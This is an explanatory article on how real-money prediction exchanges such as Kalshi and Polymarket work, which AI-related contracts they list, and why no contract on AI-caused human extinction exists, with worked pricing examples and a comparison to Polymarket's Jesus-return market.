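# Why real-money exchanges list no markets on AI-caused extinction

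## How does a contract on a real-money prediction exchange work?

A prediction market is an online exchange for event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens by a set date and nothing otherwise. Exchanges supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US agency that regulates this trade, have offered such contracts since the 1990s. Early contracts covered events such as insured property losses, bankruptcies and the weather, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). On Kalshi and Polymarket, now the two largest exchanges, people stake money on elections, football matches, the price of bitcoin, and AI questions such as which company has the top-ranked model. No real-money exchange appears to list a contract on whether AI will wipe out humanity.

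People have offered several explanations for why real-money exchanges list no markets on AI-caused extinction: someone who bet correctly on extinction could not spend the winnings, US law restricts contracts on war, terrorism and assassination, and exchanges have faced public anger over bets on disasters. All of these explanations depend on how the exchanges handle money, decide results and choose what to list.

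### Two traders and one dollar

Suppose an exchange lists a contract on whether a certain AI company will sell shares to the public by 31 December. Anna offers 6 cents for a Yes and Ben offers 94 cents for a No. Their offers add up to a dollar, so the exchange matches them and creates a contract. The full dollar stays locked up until the outcome is known. If the company goes public in time, Anna receives $1 for her 6 cents and Ben loses his 94 cents. If it doesn't, Ben receives the dollar, 6 cents more than he paid, and Anna gets nothing.

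Traders on the exchange bet against each other, and the exchange earns its money from fees. Their competing bids and offers set the price of an event contract, whereas a sportsbook sets the odds itself and takes the other side of each wager. The CFTC relies on this difference to distinguish event contracts from casino-style gambling, the National Law Review reported in October 2026.

Anna can sell her contract before the deadline. If the company hires bankers and the price of Yes climbs to 15 cents, she can sell for a profit of 9 cents, and the buyer takes over her claim to any payout. A trader can therefore make money on an event that never happens, if other traders think it more likely for a while.

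Both sides paid in advance the most they could lose. This is called full collateral, and Kalshi's rulebook requires it by barring members from any position that could lose more than the cash in their account. Exchanges for oil or wheat futures usually collect only a fraction of the possible loss up front and ask for more as prices move, which leaves some risk that a trader cannot pay. Full collateral removes that risk but ties up a lot of money, since Ben has to put up 94 cents to earn 6. UA.News' *Kalshi institutional trading volume rises 4,124%*, a summary of a November 2026 *Fortune* article, lists the requirement among the factors that may hold back further growth in professional trading on Kalshi.

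Anna and Ben also have no claim on each other. Once their orders match, a clearing house becomes the seller to Anna and the buyer to Ben, a substitution called novation. Kalshi uses an affiliated company, Kalshi Klear, which is separately registered with the CFTC as a clearing organisation. Clearing protects traders from each other, and keeping their money separate from the company's protects them if the company fails. LedgerX, a registered venue owned by the crypto exchange FTX, kept its customers' funds separate in this way, and the funds survived FTX's bankruptcy. The Block's *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules* (2026) reports that the CFTC cited that case when it proposed new rules on customer money on 3 December 2026.

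Polymarket's offshore exchange instead uses a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single company controls. The program locks up a dollar's worth of digital currency and issues one Yes token and one No token backed by it. Whoever holds the winning token can later redeem it for the dollar.

### Why traders read the price as a probability

Suppose a third trader, Clara, thinks there is a 10% chance of a share sale. To her, a Yes contract is worth an average of 0.10 × $1, or 10 cents. At a price of 6 cents, she expects to gain 4 cents on each contract, two thirds of her stake, so she buys.

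The same calculation works for any belief. If a trader thinks the probability of Yes is *p* and a Yes costs *c* dollars, buying it brings an expected gain of *p* − *c*. A No costs 1 − *c* and pays $1 with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected gain is *c* − *p*. At a Yes price of 6 cents, anyone who believes the chance is above 6% has a reason to buy Yes, and anyone who believes it is lower has a reason to buy No. Clara and others like her push the price up as they buy, until the money on the two sides balances. People therefore treat a Yes at 60 cents as a 60% chance, though the Congressional Research Service limits this reading to liquid markets, which have enough trading for the price to be informative.

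A contract's price only approximates the probability of the event. Fees reduce the profit from a 4-cent edge. Money in a contract could also earn interest elsewhere, which matters more when the deadline is further off. A No contract that costs 94 cents and pays $1 after five years returns about 1.2% a year. Even a trader who is certain that the event will not happen may find that a poor use of money, and then nobody pushes the Yes price down to the correct level. Under Kalshi's rules, the clearing house may pay interest on account balances, which would reduce the effect, but it sets the rate itself.

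The smallest price step also limits how low a probability traders can express. Kalshi set the step at one cent in a 2022 contract filing, so traders on that contract cannot express a chance of one in a thousand. The same filing capped the loss a member could risk on the contract at $25,000, which also limits how far one confident person can move the price. Whether prices formed this way forecast better than other methods is an empirical question.

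### Who declares the result

Settlement means deciding whether the event happened and then paying the winners. Kalshi makes this decision itself. Each contract's written terms name a source, such as a government agency or a sports league, and staff apply the terms to what the source publishes, as Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* explains. Kalshi usually adds the money to winners' cash balances within about three hours of a known outcome, according to its *market faqs*, or later if the official data are slow to arrive.

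Kalshi also has rules for when something goes wrong. It may name a new source if the old one becomes unavailable, or move the expiry date. It may refer a doubtful result to its Outcome Review Committee, which has 24 hours to make a decision that nobody can appeal. If no one can tell whether the event happened, Kalshi may pay both sides at the last traded price, so if a contract last traded at 10 cents, the Yes holder gets 10 cents and the No holder gets 90. If that price looks unfair, the committee divides the money as it sees fit. In March 2026 Kalshi moved to add a rule for the death of the person a contract is mainly about. Under the new wording, reported in DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, Kalshi may settle at the last price before the death.

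To move credited funds from Kalshi to a bank, a member must request a withdrawal. Kalshi passes the request to the clearing house within one business day, and the clearing house instructs its bank to send the funds to the member's bank. Kalshi may suspend a withdrawal that circumstances make "impossible or impractical to fulfill".

On Polymarket's offshore exchange the company does not decide most results itself. It uses an oracle, a service that supplies facts about the outside world to programs on a blockchain. The oracle, UMA, rests on a procedure that Polymarket sets out in its documentation:

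1. Anyone may propose an outcome by putting up a bond, typically $750. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the bond.
2. For two hours anyone else may dispute the proposal by putting up the same amount. If nobody does, the proposal stands and the market settles.
3. A dispute opens a second round with a new proposal. If somebody disputes that one too, the parties argue their case in UMA's online channels for a day or two.
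4. People who hold UMA's own digital token then vote on the answer, which takes about another 48 hours.

A contested market takes four to six days to settle. The company may publish a clarification of the market's rules along the way, but it can't change the basic intent of the question. Some simple markets on whether a price goes up or down skip this procedure and settle automatically from a data feed.

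### How a contract gets listed

An exchange that offers event contracts to the American public must register with the CFTC as a designated contract market. Until 2000, an exchange needed the agency's approval for each new contract and had to show that trading in it would not be contrary to the public interest. Congress removed both requirements that year. A registered exchange can now list a contract by self-certification, filing the terms with the CFTC and declaring that they comply with the law. Kalshi makes this declaration in one line of its filings.

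Trading can begin on the next business day, according to the CFTC's June proposed rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). In the same document, the agency describes its power to stop a certified contract as limited. It can suspend a listing while it pursues a charge of false certification or seeks a change in the terms, and it can sue an exchange for breaking other rules, such as the one against contracts that traders could easily manipulate. It can also bar contracts that involve certain activities, such as war and terrorism, if it finds the contracts contrary to the public interest. It approved a final rule on that power on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).

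The lighter procedure had little effect at first. The Congressional Research Service counted about five new event contracts a year on registered exchanges between 2006 and 2020, then 131 in 2021 and roughly 1,600 in 2025. Under this procedure, a contract on extinction can trade without an official's prior approval, but an exchange must be willing to certify it, and the CFTC may intervene afterwards.

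### Which venues answer to the CFTC

Kalshi is a registered exchange. Polymarket operates two venues with different legal positions. In January 2022 the company behind it agreed to pay $1.4 million to settle CFTC charges that it had offered event contracts without registering, and to wind down the markets that did not comply. It closed its site to American customers and continued to operate abroad. In 2025 it bought QCEX, a small exchange with a CFTC licence, and late that year it opened Polymarket US, which the CFTC regulates.

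The offshore exchange still operates without a CFTC registration and, by the latest split available, is still the larger of the two. Polymarket US accounted for 39% of the company's trading volume in July 2026, up from 4% in January, according to the Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026). The 2022 case showed that the agency takes an interest in offshore venues too. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*, noted a report in October that the CFTC had reopened an investigation into Americans' access to Polymarket.

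Permissionless markets such as Augur, which launched in 2018, are programs on a public blockchain. They are not registered with the CFTC, and any user can create a contract without filing anything or getting a company's approval.

Regulators and courts still disagree about who governs registered exchanges. Many states regard sports contracts as unlicensed gambling. One federal appeals court has found that these contracts are probably swaps, a type of derivative under the CFTC's authority, but two others have found that they probably are not. In November 2026 the CFTC gave registered exchanges until 5 December to open their markets to customers in every state or explain why they could not. Lowenstein Sandler's *FinTech Five* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of 43 states asked the CFTC to withdraw its proposal to classify sports contracts as swaps.

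Play-money sites such as Manifold run similar markets, but users stake points they cannot exchange for cash. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus have no trading. Users state probabilities, and the site combines them and scores each person's record.

### How much money changes hands

The combined monthly volume of Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $2 billion in July 2025 to $53 billion in July 2026, according to the Pew Research Center, which used data from The Block. Volume fell to $47 billion in August, after the football World Cup. In one week in late September, the two companies handled $19.46 billion, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume Nears $20B as Polymarket US Takes Bigger Share* (2026).

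The highest monthly volume figure so far is $123.6 billion, for October 2026. It deserves some caution because it comes from the investment firm a16z crypto through a machine-written news item, Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). But it fits the other numbers. The item reports a 58% rise from September, which implies about $78 billion for that month, and DeFi Rate's weekly figure points to a similar amount.

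These totals usually show notional volume, which counts each contract at its $1 face value, whatever the trader paid, and counts it again each time it changes hands. Notional volume therefore measures turnover, not the money at risk on a given day.

Most of the trading is on sports. By Gouker's figures, Kalshi handled about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and about $68 billion of that involved parlays, combined bets that pay only if every part comes true. In Pew's data for July, sports made up 79% of trading on the two platforms. Everything outside sports, politics and cryptocurrency came to $2.8 billion, or about 5%, and most contracts on AI must fall into this category.

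## Which AI contracts do the exchanges list, and where does the list stop?

Kalshi and Polymarket list dozens of contracts on AI. Most concern the companies that build it: whose model ranks first, when the next model comes out, how much a company is worth. A few touch on safety. A search in December 2026 found no contract that pays out if AI kills everyone.

That gap is odd given the exchanges' stated purpose. Tarek Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, plans to "financialize everything and create a tradable asset out of any difference in opinion", according to *p(doom)*, Knuppel's essay on the people who trade on these sites. Opinions on the chance of AI catastrophe range widely. Knuppel puts the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's estimate at 0%, Elon Musk's at around 20% and that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, at over 95%. An extinction contract, an event contract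 that pays if AI kills all humans by a set date, would let them trade on that difference.

### Rankings and release dates

The main AI contract is a bet on who will have the best model on a given date. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026), a study of listings on both exchanges up to March 2026, found $25 million in trading on such questions.

To decide which model is "best", the exchanges use Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. For December 2026, both exchanges rely on Arena's text ranking on the last day of the month, but DeFi Rate found small differences in the terms. Kalshi's contracts are on named models and Polymarket's are on companies. Kalshi checks the ranking at 10 a.m. New York time and Polymarket at noon. Kalshi breaks ties by higher Arena score, then by more votes, then by earlier release. Someone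 who buys Yes on one exchange and No on the other, expecting that one of them must pay, could lose both bets.

Kalshi also runs a weekly version. Asterisk doubts that anyone choosing an AI supplier or writing a regulation could learn much from it, because a week is too short to matter for those decisions and AI experts do not consider Arena's votes a credible measure of quality.

Traders also bet on when AI models will be released. Bets on the release of one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million, according to The Information, a technology news site. A Polymarket contract on when Anthropic would release its Claude Mythos model had drawn about $366,000 by spring 2026.

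### Artificial general intelligence, valuations and the bubble

Kalshi lists a contract on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person. Under the terms copied in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the contract settles as Yes if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the source for the result. In April 2026, a Yes cost 15 cents for an announcement before 2027, 26 cents for one before 2028 and 44 cents for one before 2030.

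The contract's outcome depends on what OpenAI announces, although people often read these prices as forecasts of when AGI will arrive. OpenAI could build AGI without announcing it, or announce it using a definition that few others accept. If a rival built AGI first and OpenAI announced nothing, the contract would still settle as No.

Company valuations have drawn more trading. Anthropic filed to go public in late October 2026, and Polymarket soon listed more than a dozen contracts on the sale. The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026) reported $6 million in trading by 28 October on when the shares would list, and about $3 million on the company's value at the close of trading. Kalshi took bets on which bank would lead the sale. Together, the two exchanges' contracts on the offering drew tens of millions of dollars in trading.

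Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, one of the smaller contracts, has eight outcomes, including no listing by the end of 2027. After the filing, traders favoured a value between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, at about 66 cents. A Yes on that range cost 68.3 cents to buy and a No cost 37.3 cents, so a pair that will pay exactly $1 cost $1.056. A gap that wide is a sign of thin trading, even though the share sale is one of the most talked-about of the year.

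Smaller venues list similar contracts. Ventuals offers a perpetual future that tracks Anthropic's estimated value until the company lists its shares. That estimate fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion when the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026, then recovered within days, according to a later instalment of *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on prediction markets.

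Polymarket also has a contract on whether the "AI bubble" will burst. On 10 October 2026 it posted on X that traders saw a 6% chance of this by the end of the year, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) told investors that real-money prices implied a 94% chance that the AI trade would hold. The post did not define a burst, so without the contract's terms, readers can't tell whether a 40% fall in chip shares would count. In Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, a researcher named Borghesi similarly warns that prices on scientific risks may reflect the mood of the moment or the wording of a contract.

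### The closest the list comes to AI-caused harm

Two kinds of contract come closer to AI safety, and one of them is on government action. Orrery's *The market moved* shows a Polymarket contract on whether the US government will remove public access to another Anthropic model in 2026. A Yes share cost 31 cents, and total trading was $10,400.

The other kind of contract is on pauses in AI development, and one of these is the closest listed contract to AI-caused harm. Kalshi opened it on 19 December 2024. According to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, it settles as Yes if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses "any AI research training or development for safety reasons" before 1 January 2027. The New York Times is the source for the result. The Yes price was 13% in June 2026, before AI companies announced safety pauses later in the year, any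 of which could have settled the contract. In October, Polymarket listed a narrower contract on whether Anthropic would pause training by the end of that month, with Yes priced at 40%.

| Contract | Exchange | Price of Yes | Volume | Last date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | Kalshi | 44 cents (April 2026) | – | 31 December 2029 | Solflare |
| Anthropic lists at $1.5–1.75 trillion | Polymarket | about 66 cents (autumn 2026) | $319,365, all outcomes | 31 December 2027 | Polymarket |
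| A major AI company pauses research for safety | Kalshi | 13 cents (June 2026) | $27,258 (February 2026) | 1 January 2027 | Solflare; Longterm Wiki |
| US government removes another Anthropic model | Polymarket | 31 cents (2026) | $10,400 | 31 December 2026 | Orrery |
| AI bubble bursts | Polymarket | 6 cents (October 2026) | – | 31 December 2026 | 24/7 Wall St. |

The pause contract covers an event far less severe than extinction. It pays when a company takes a precaution, whether or not AI has hurt anyone, and a week's halt to one project might be enough. A company might pause because its model was dangerous or because its managers had become more careful. Greater care would make a catastrophe less likely, so a rise in the contract's price could be good news or bad. If AI killed everyone without any company pausing first, the contract should resolve to No.

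Many possible events fall between a pause and extinction, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills a thousand people or an AI system that shuts down a power grid. These would be survivable catastrophes, meaning grave disasters after which traders, courts and money still exist. No contract on one caused by AI turned up either. The exchanges do list contracts on other dangers. Asterisk counted 2,821 that help people monitor risks such as a Pakistani strike on India, a US bank failure or 10,000 measles cases in a year. Together they had $3.8 billion in trading, and the median contract had $82,000, three times as much as the pause contract had drawn by February.

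### Does an extinction contract exist anywhere?

Manifold, a play-money exchange, has a user-written market on the question "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100?" According to Knuppel, it stood at 14% in early 2026, with 805 traders and 4 million of the site's points in total trading.

One general web search and one news search on 4 December 2026 found no real-money contract on AI-caused extinction, past or present. This is reasonable evidence about Kalshi and Polymarket, whose listings get constant press coverage. It is weaker evidence about smaller exchanges and permissionless ones such as Augur, which were not checked individually and where an untraded contract would leave little trace.

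The searches also found no statement from any exchange about why it lists no extinction contract, although neither search looked for one specifically. The published explanations come from commentators. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, from September 2026, argues that there is little point in buying protection if the sellers will not be around to pay. In January, Astral Codex Ten named "Will AI be misaligned?" (roughly, whether AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend) among the important questions that Kalshi and Polymarket do not cover well. It said many such questions take too long to settle, depend on some other event happening first, or are hard to judge. It called all of these problems solvable, but said the exchanges had little reason to solve them while sports betting was making them rich.

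### Who chooses, and what pays

Kalshi and Polymarket decide which markets to list on their sites. Asterisk notes that Manifold is the only well-known site that lets users create their own. One interested user was therefore enough to create Manifold's extinction question, while listing the same question on Kalshi would require staff to write the terms, certify that they comply with the law and defend the result.

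Kalshi can list new contracts with little work when they follow a pattern. It files large batches of nearly identical contracts that differ only in a number or a date. For example, "Bitcoin above $90,000 on Friday" can use the same terms as "Bitcoin above $95,000 on Friday". By January 2026, Kalshi was settling close to five thousand contracts a month, compared with about a thousand on Polymarket, according to Astral Codex Ten. An extinction contract fits no existing pattern, so somebody would have to draft it from scratch.

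The exchanges earn fees on trades, so they gain most from contracts that people trade often. Panero's *The Casinoification of Our Culture* cites trade-press figures from November 2026 that put Kalshi's trading at more than $1 trillion a year and its revenue at $1.5 billion. These second-hand figures imply that Kalshi earns roughly 0.15% of the face value of the contracts traded, or 15 cents per hundred contracts. At that rate, the $25 million of trading on top AI models would bring in $37,500, and the pause contract would have earned Kalshi about $41 in its first 14 months.

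Sport brings in far more, accounting for 89% of Kalshi's volume in 2025, by Knuppel's figure. Astral Codex Ten put sport's monthly share early in 2026 at 81% on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket. Asterisk found that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections together made up more than 80% of Polymarket's volume. It also examined about 194,000 contracts on the two exchanges and classed 6,797 of them, or 3.5%, as potentially useful to anyone besides the people betting on them.

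A football match suits an exchange because it pays out the same evening, so the winners can bet their money again the next day. A dollar backing weekly contracts can support 52 of them in a year, while one backing an extinction contract that runs to 2100 stays locked up for more than seventy years. The exchange still earns a fee when traders sell the contract before then, but people have less reason to trade when little relevant news arrives. The long wait also distorts the price.

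Kalshi already has a contract with a very distant date. Hugging Face's *kalshi scraper*, a dataset of Kalshi's listings, includes one on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before 1 August 2099 or his own death, whichever comes first. By April 2026, a little over seven months after it opened, traders had exchanged about 116,000 contracts and still held about 40,000. That trading brings in about $175 at Kalshi's average rate.

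A nearer deadline would release the money sooner but would probably earn the exchange less in fees. Kalshi's fee is higher when the outcome is more uncertain. If it is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), a common measure of uncertainty where *p* is the price in dollars, the exchange would earn roughly 8% as much per contract at 2 cents as at 50 cents (about 0.02 compared with 0.25). An extinction contract with a deadline next year would probably trade at a cent or two. One with a deadline in 2100 might trade at Manifold's 14 cents, where the fee would be about half the maximum, but its traders would have their money tied up for the rest of their lives.

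### Could lack of commercial interest explain the absence?

An extinction contract would earn very little. Contracts on worthy topics have also done poorly on these exchanges. When Kalshi opened in 2021, it listed weekly contracts on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, the kind of question that experts had wanted to see. They averaged $8,000 in trading, Asterisk reports, and no hospital system or public health agency used the forecasts. On Manifold, 805 traders answered a question about extinction when it cost them nothing, but it is unknown how many people would put up cash.

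The exchanges list many contracts that earn almost nothing. Kalshi kept the pause contract open even though its trading generated only about $41 in fees. Polymarket lists a contract on the removal of an Anthropic model, with $10,400 in volume. It has also taken bets on the second coming of Jesus Christ and, according to Knuppel, then opened a second market on the price of the first. Kalshi accepts dates as late as 2099. The exchanges can therefore hardly reject an extinction contract as too far-fetched, too distant or too small. If low revenue were the only obstacle, they would probably list one, and it would attract a few thousand dollars.

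The publicity might make such a contract worth listing at a loss. Both exchanges promote their odds on social media, and a price on human extinction would make headlines. The attention could also do harm, and one exchange has already removed a contract on a nuclear detonation.

Low revenue probably matters in a different way, by making the exchanges easy to deter. If a contract brings in $200, a few hours of a lawyer's time or one hostile news story would cost the exchange more than that. Even weak legal or reputational objections can therefore be enough to keep an exchange from listing an extinction contract.

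This reasoning applies to companies that choose their own listings, not to Augur and similar exchanges. It is uncertain whether anyone has opened an extinction contract on those exchanges. If nobody has, the more likely reason is that traders do not want to buy one.

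## What would traders be paid if AI caused human extinction?

Traders would receive nothing they could use. A trader who had correctly bet on extinction would be dead, and so would everyone she could have paid. Because the winnings would be useless, the contract's price would not track the risk, and people who only wanted a forecast would learn nothing from it.

Suppose an extinction contract opens in December 2026 and pays $1 if AI has killed all humans by 31 December 2030. Anna, who bought Yes in the earlier share-sale example, puts the chance at 30%. Ben, who bought No, puts it at 5%. On almost any other subject, a disagreement that large would be enough for them to trade.

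### What Anna and Ben would bid

Anna loses her stake if humanity survives and wins a dollar she can't spend if it doesn't. A Yes contract she plans to hold to the end is therefore worth nothing to her, even if she puts the risk at 90%.

Ben collects $1 if humanity survives. If everyone dies, he loses his stake, but he would have been no better off keeping the money in a bank. He can therefore ignore that outcome and work out what a dollar at the end of 2030 is worth now. US Treasury bills pay about 4% a year (Parry, 2026, *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?*). At that rate, 85.5 cents grows to a dollar in four years (1 ÷ 1.04⁴ = 0.855), so Ben will pay at most 85.5 cents for a No. The prices of Yes and No must add up to a dollar, so his bid is equivalent to offering Yes at 14.5 cents.

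Ben's opinion of the risk doesn't affect his bid either. Even if he thought extinction was as likely as not, his No and his Treasury bills would become useless in the same cases, and he would still choose whichever paid more in the others. *Bets on an Extreme Future*, a forum post on this kind of wager, notes that savings could also lose their meaning in an extreme utopia. That would reduce the value of a No and a Treasury bill together, so it wouldn't change Ben's choice.

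Anna bids zero, Ben offers at 14.5 cents, and they don't trade. The midpoint, about 7 cents, is just half of Ben's interest bill, so it isn't a market forecast.

A contract on a survivable catastrophe, such as an AI system shutting down a power grid, would work differently. If Anna again put the chance at 30% and Ben put it at 5%, Anna would pay up to 30% of 85.5 cents, or 25.6 cents, for a Yes. Ben would pay up to 95% of 85.5 cents, or 81.2 cents, for a No, which is the same as selling a Yes for at least 18.8 cents. They could agree on any price between 18.8 and 25.6 cents.

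Ben would offer Yes at a lower price if the exchange paid interest on his stake. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions to eligible US customers with an average balance of at least $250. If Ben could earn 4% elsewhere, waiting would cost him about half a percentage point a year, and he could offer Yes at about 2 cents. If the exchange paid the full 4%, waiting would cost him nothing and his price would drop to zero.

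| Contract ending in 2030 | Interest on stakes | Most Anna would pay for Yes | Least Ben would take for Yes | Do they trade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts down a power grid | None | 25.6 cents | 18.8 cents | Yes |
| AI shuts down a power grid | 4% | 30 cents | 5 cents | Yes |
| AI kills all humans | None | 0 | 14.5 cents | No |
| AI kills all humans | 4% | 0 | 0 | Only at a price of zero |

Interest makes the power-grid price more useful because it widens the range of prices at which traders with the two opinions would trade with each other. On the extinction contract, interest only lowers the offer from 14.5 cents towards zero. Neither price depends on the risk of extinction, and an exchange with a minimum price step of one cent couldn't record a trade at zero.

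Interest affects prices on real exchanges too. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) examines Polymarket contracts on which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week, leaving out those that later reversed sharply. The near-certain side tended to sell for less the longer the contract had to run. The paper treats a price as a probability multiplied by a discount for locked-up money, and correcting for the estimated discount removed roughly 48% to 88% of this pattern. The method can't fully separate the discount from real doubt about the outcome, so the discount's true effect may be smaller. Only the discount affects what Ben will pay for an extinction contract, whereas the probability also affects what he will pay for an ordinary one.

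Long-dated contracts on unlikely events tend to be too expensive. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) attributes this to the two sides putting up different amounts of money. If an event has a 20% chance and Yes costs 18 cents, a buyer expects to earn 2 cents on 18, a return of 11%. If Yes costs 22 cents, a trader can push the price back down by buying No for 78 cents, but expects to earn the same 2 cents, a return of about 2.5%. Traders therefore have more reason to raise a low price than to lower a high one. If the price of an extinction contract rose above zero, it might stay there for a long time.

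### Could Anna buy Yes and sell it during a scare?

Anna could profit by selling her Yes early. She could buy it for 2 cents, sell it for 6 cents after an alarming week of news about AI, and still have time to spend the money. If enough people planned to do this, the price of Yes would be above zero and would rise when people became more afraid.

But whoever buys at 6 cents has no more use for the payout than Anna did, so he must expect to sell at 8 cents to someone who expects to sell at 10. The last holder loses the stake whether or not humanity survives. If all traders saw this, nobody would buy on the final day. Nobody would then buy the day before, because they would have no one to sell to, and the same reasoning rules out buying on every earlier day back to the opening.

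Not all traders reason that far ahead, and people do buy things in the hope of finding a more eager buyer, so a resale market could exist. Its price would reflect how much traders expect others to pay for extinction tickets before the deadline. That might rise with the real danger if there were public warnings, but it might also rise because of a popular film. A threat that only a few specialists had noticed would barely affect the price, and if extinction came without warning, there would be no period of public alarm in which to sell at a profit.

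Only a trader who already holds No can use a Yes without reselling it. Polymarket's *Positions & Tokens* explains that users can exchange one Yes token and one No token for a dollar at any time. If Ben has bought a No and needs cash, he can buy a Yes, combine the two and get his dollar years early. Getting it four years early could be worth up to 14.5 cents to him. Yes would then have a price even if everyone were certain that humanity would survive, and the price would depend on how badly people like Ben wanted their money back.

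*Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* (Neyman, 2025) describes a similar case from the 2024 US presidential election. A week before the vote, Polymarket prices implied that Kamala Harris had about a 0.3% chance of winning safe Republican states such as Kentucky. On election day the figure jumped to about 1.5%, which Neyman attributes to No holders selling because they urgently needed cash for other bets. Neyman thought her real chance in Kentucky was about 0.1%. Anyone who bought Yes shares at the lower price and sold them at the higher one got back five times their stake, although her chances had hardly changed.

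People who sincerely expect the world to end soon may prefer to spend their money now, so those who hold No shares might pay somewhat more to get out. But the same fear would make people less willing to hold any long-term savings, and interest rates would show that better than the price of a thinly traded contract.

### What happened when people bet on the return of Jesus

Polymarket has a yearly contract that pays if Jesus Christ returns by 31 December. It shares the main problem of an extinction contract, which is that a winner might have no use for the money. A commenter on Neyman's post made this point about the 2025 contract. The broadcaster Stu Burguiere also asked what the point of having money would be, in Blaze Media's *No one knows the day or hour of Jesus’ return* (2026).

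Traders bought Yes anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Why are bettors wagering millions on whether Jesus will return* (2026) reports that about $3.3 million was staked on the two sides of the 2025 contract. The price of Yes stayed above 3 cents for most of the spring, and Gebele and Matthes note that No cost about 96 cents for months. Traders who bought No in April earned 5.5% a year before fees, more than Treasury bills paid. Polymarket declared No the winner on 1 January.

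The 2026 contract has been much busier, with more than $70 million in trading by December, according to Parry. Most of this was the same money being traded repeatedly. In June, CryptoSlate's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* (2026) showed $63.7 million in total trading but only $1.83 million in open contracts. With Yes at 2.1 cents, the Yes tickets were worth a total of about $38,000, while the No holders had about $1.8 million locked up.

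The traders probably earned no interest on their stakes. Polymarket pays a 4% annual reward to people who hold positions in selected long-dated markets. In March 2026, thirteen markets qualified, all about elections, national leaders or a ceasefire in Ukraine.

The contract is therefore a fair test of the theory about Ben. If nobody expects to collect on Yes, and No buyers can earn 4% elsewhere, Yes should cost about 3.8 cents with a year to go and fall steadily to zero. The table compares that prediction with four prices from 2026. The February price, the highest of the four, comes from *When Derivatives Distort The Odds On Polymarket, Fake News Follows* (Edelstein, 2026).

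| Date in 2026 | Actual price of Yes | Price predicted from 4% interest alone | Source of actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early January | 2 cents | 3.8 cents | Los Angeles Times |
| 10 February | 4.7 cents | 3.4 cents | Edelstein |
| 12 June | 2.1 cents | 2.1 cents | CryptoSlate |
| 22 November | 0.9 cents | 0.4 cents | Blaze Media |

The June price fits almost exactly, but the others don't. In January, buyers of No were accepting a return of about 2% for the year, half of what Treasury bills paid. In November, they could have earned the equivalent of almost 9% a year by waiting 39 days, but too few did so to push the price down. The cost of waiting seems to explain why the price is a few cents rather than a few hundredths of a cent, but it doesn't explain the movements within that range.

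The February peak instead came about because Polymarket had opened the second market mentioned earlier, on whether the price of the first would pass 5 cents. The first contract had been trading at around 2.5 cents. People who had bet on a rise could improve their chances of winning by buying Yes in the first market, and they drove its price to 4.7 cents before the attempt failed. One trader called the second market "100% manipulation", according to Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* (2026). Edelstein reports that Polymarket advertised the improved odds on X. He also quotes the economist Rajiv Sethi, who argued that the price movements had nothing to do with gathering information. A similar side bet could double the quoted chance of human extinction in a few days without any news about AI.

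Neyman favoured the theory that people who buy Yes in a normal week hope to sell to No holders who need cash. Neyman rejected three simple explanations: that some buyers believe in an imminent return, that some hope Polymarket will declare the wrong result, and that some find the bet funny. A well-known Manifold user who said he knew the largest Yes holders agreed that the hope of reselling was part of the reason, and said the other part was Polymarket's payments to people who post orders. Polymarket's *Liquidity rewards* confirms that the payment formula favours traders who post on both sides, so some bids for Yes may come from people collecting these payments.

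Neyman may have dismissed the simple explanations too quickly. Several commenters thought someone might plausibly spend a few hundred dollars on a joke. Only about $38,000 of Yes tickets existed, so a few jokers or believers could have held up the price. If the largest Yes holder in 2026 was planning to resell, the plan had gone badly, because that trader had lost about $58,000 by late November.

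Nearly everyone trading the contract agrees that the chance is close to zero, so it can't show what would happen if many traders took the risk seriously. But it does show that the argument about Anna and Ben goes too far in ruling out any trade. An extinction contract would probably find some buyers, trade at a few cents and bring in fees. The payoff problem is therefore a good reason to distrust the price, but a weaker reason for an exchange not to list the contract.

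### Who would declare the result?

The Jesus contract relied on "a consensus of credible sources", and it was easy to settle because people were still alive on 1 January. The same rule could settle an extinction contract as No, but if humans went extinct, no sources would be left to settle it as Yes.

Kalshi's traders would be paid nothing. The staff who determine results and the Outcome Review Committee members who handle doubtful ones would be dead, and the government agency or newspaper that staff check would have stopped publishing. Even if a Yes were somehow declared, Anna would not be alive to request her money, and the clearing house would need a working bank to send it.

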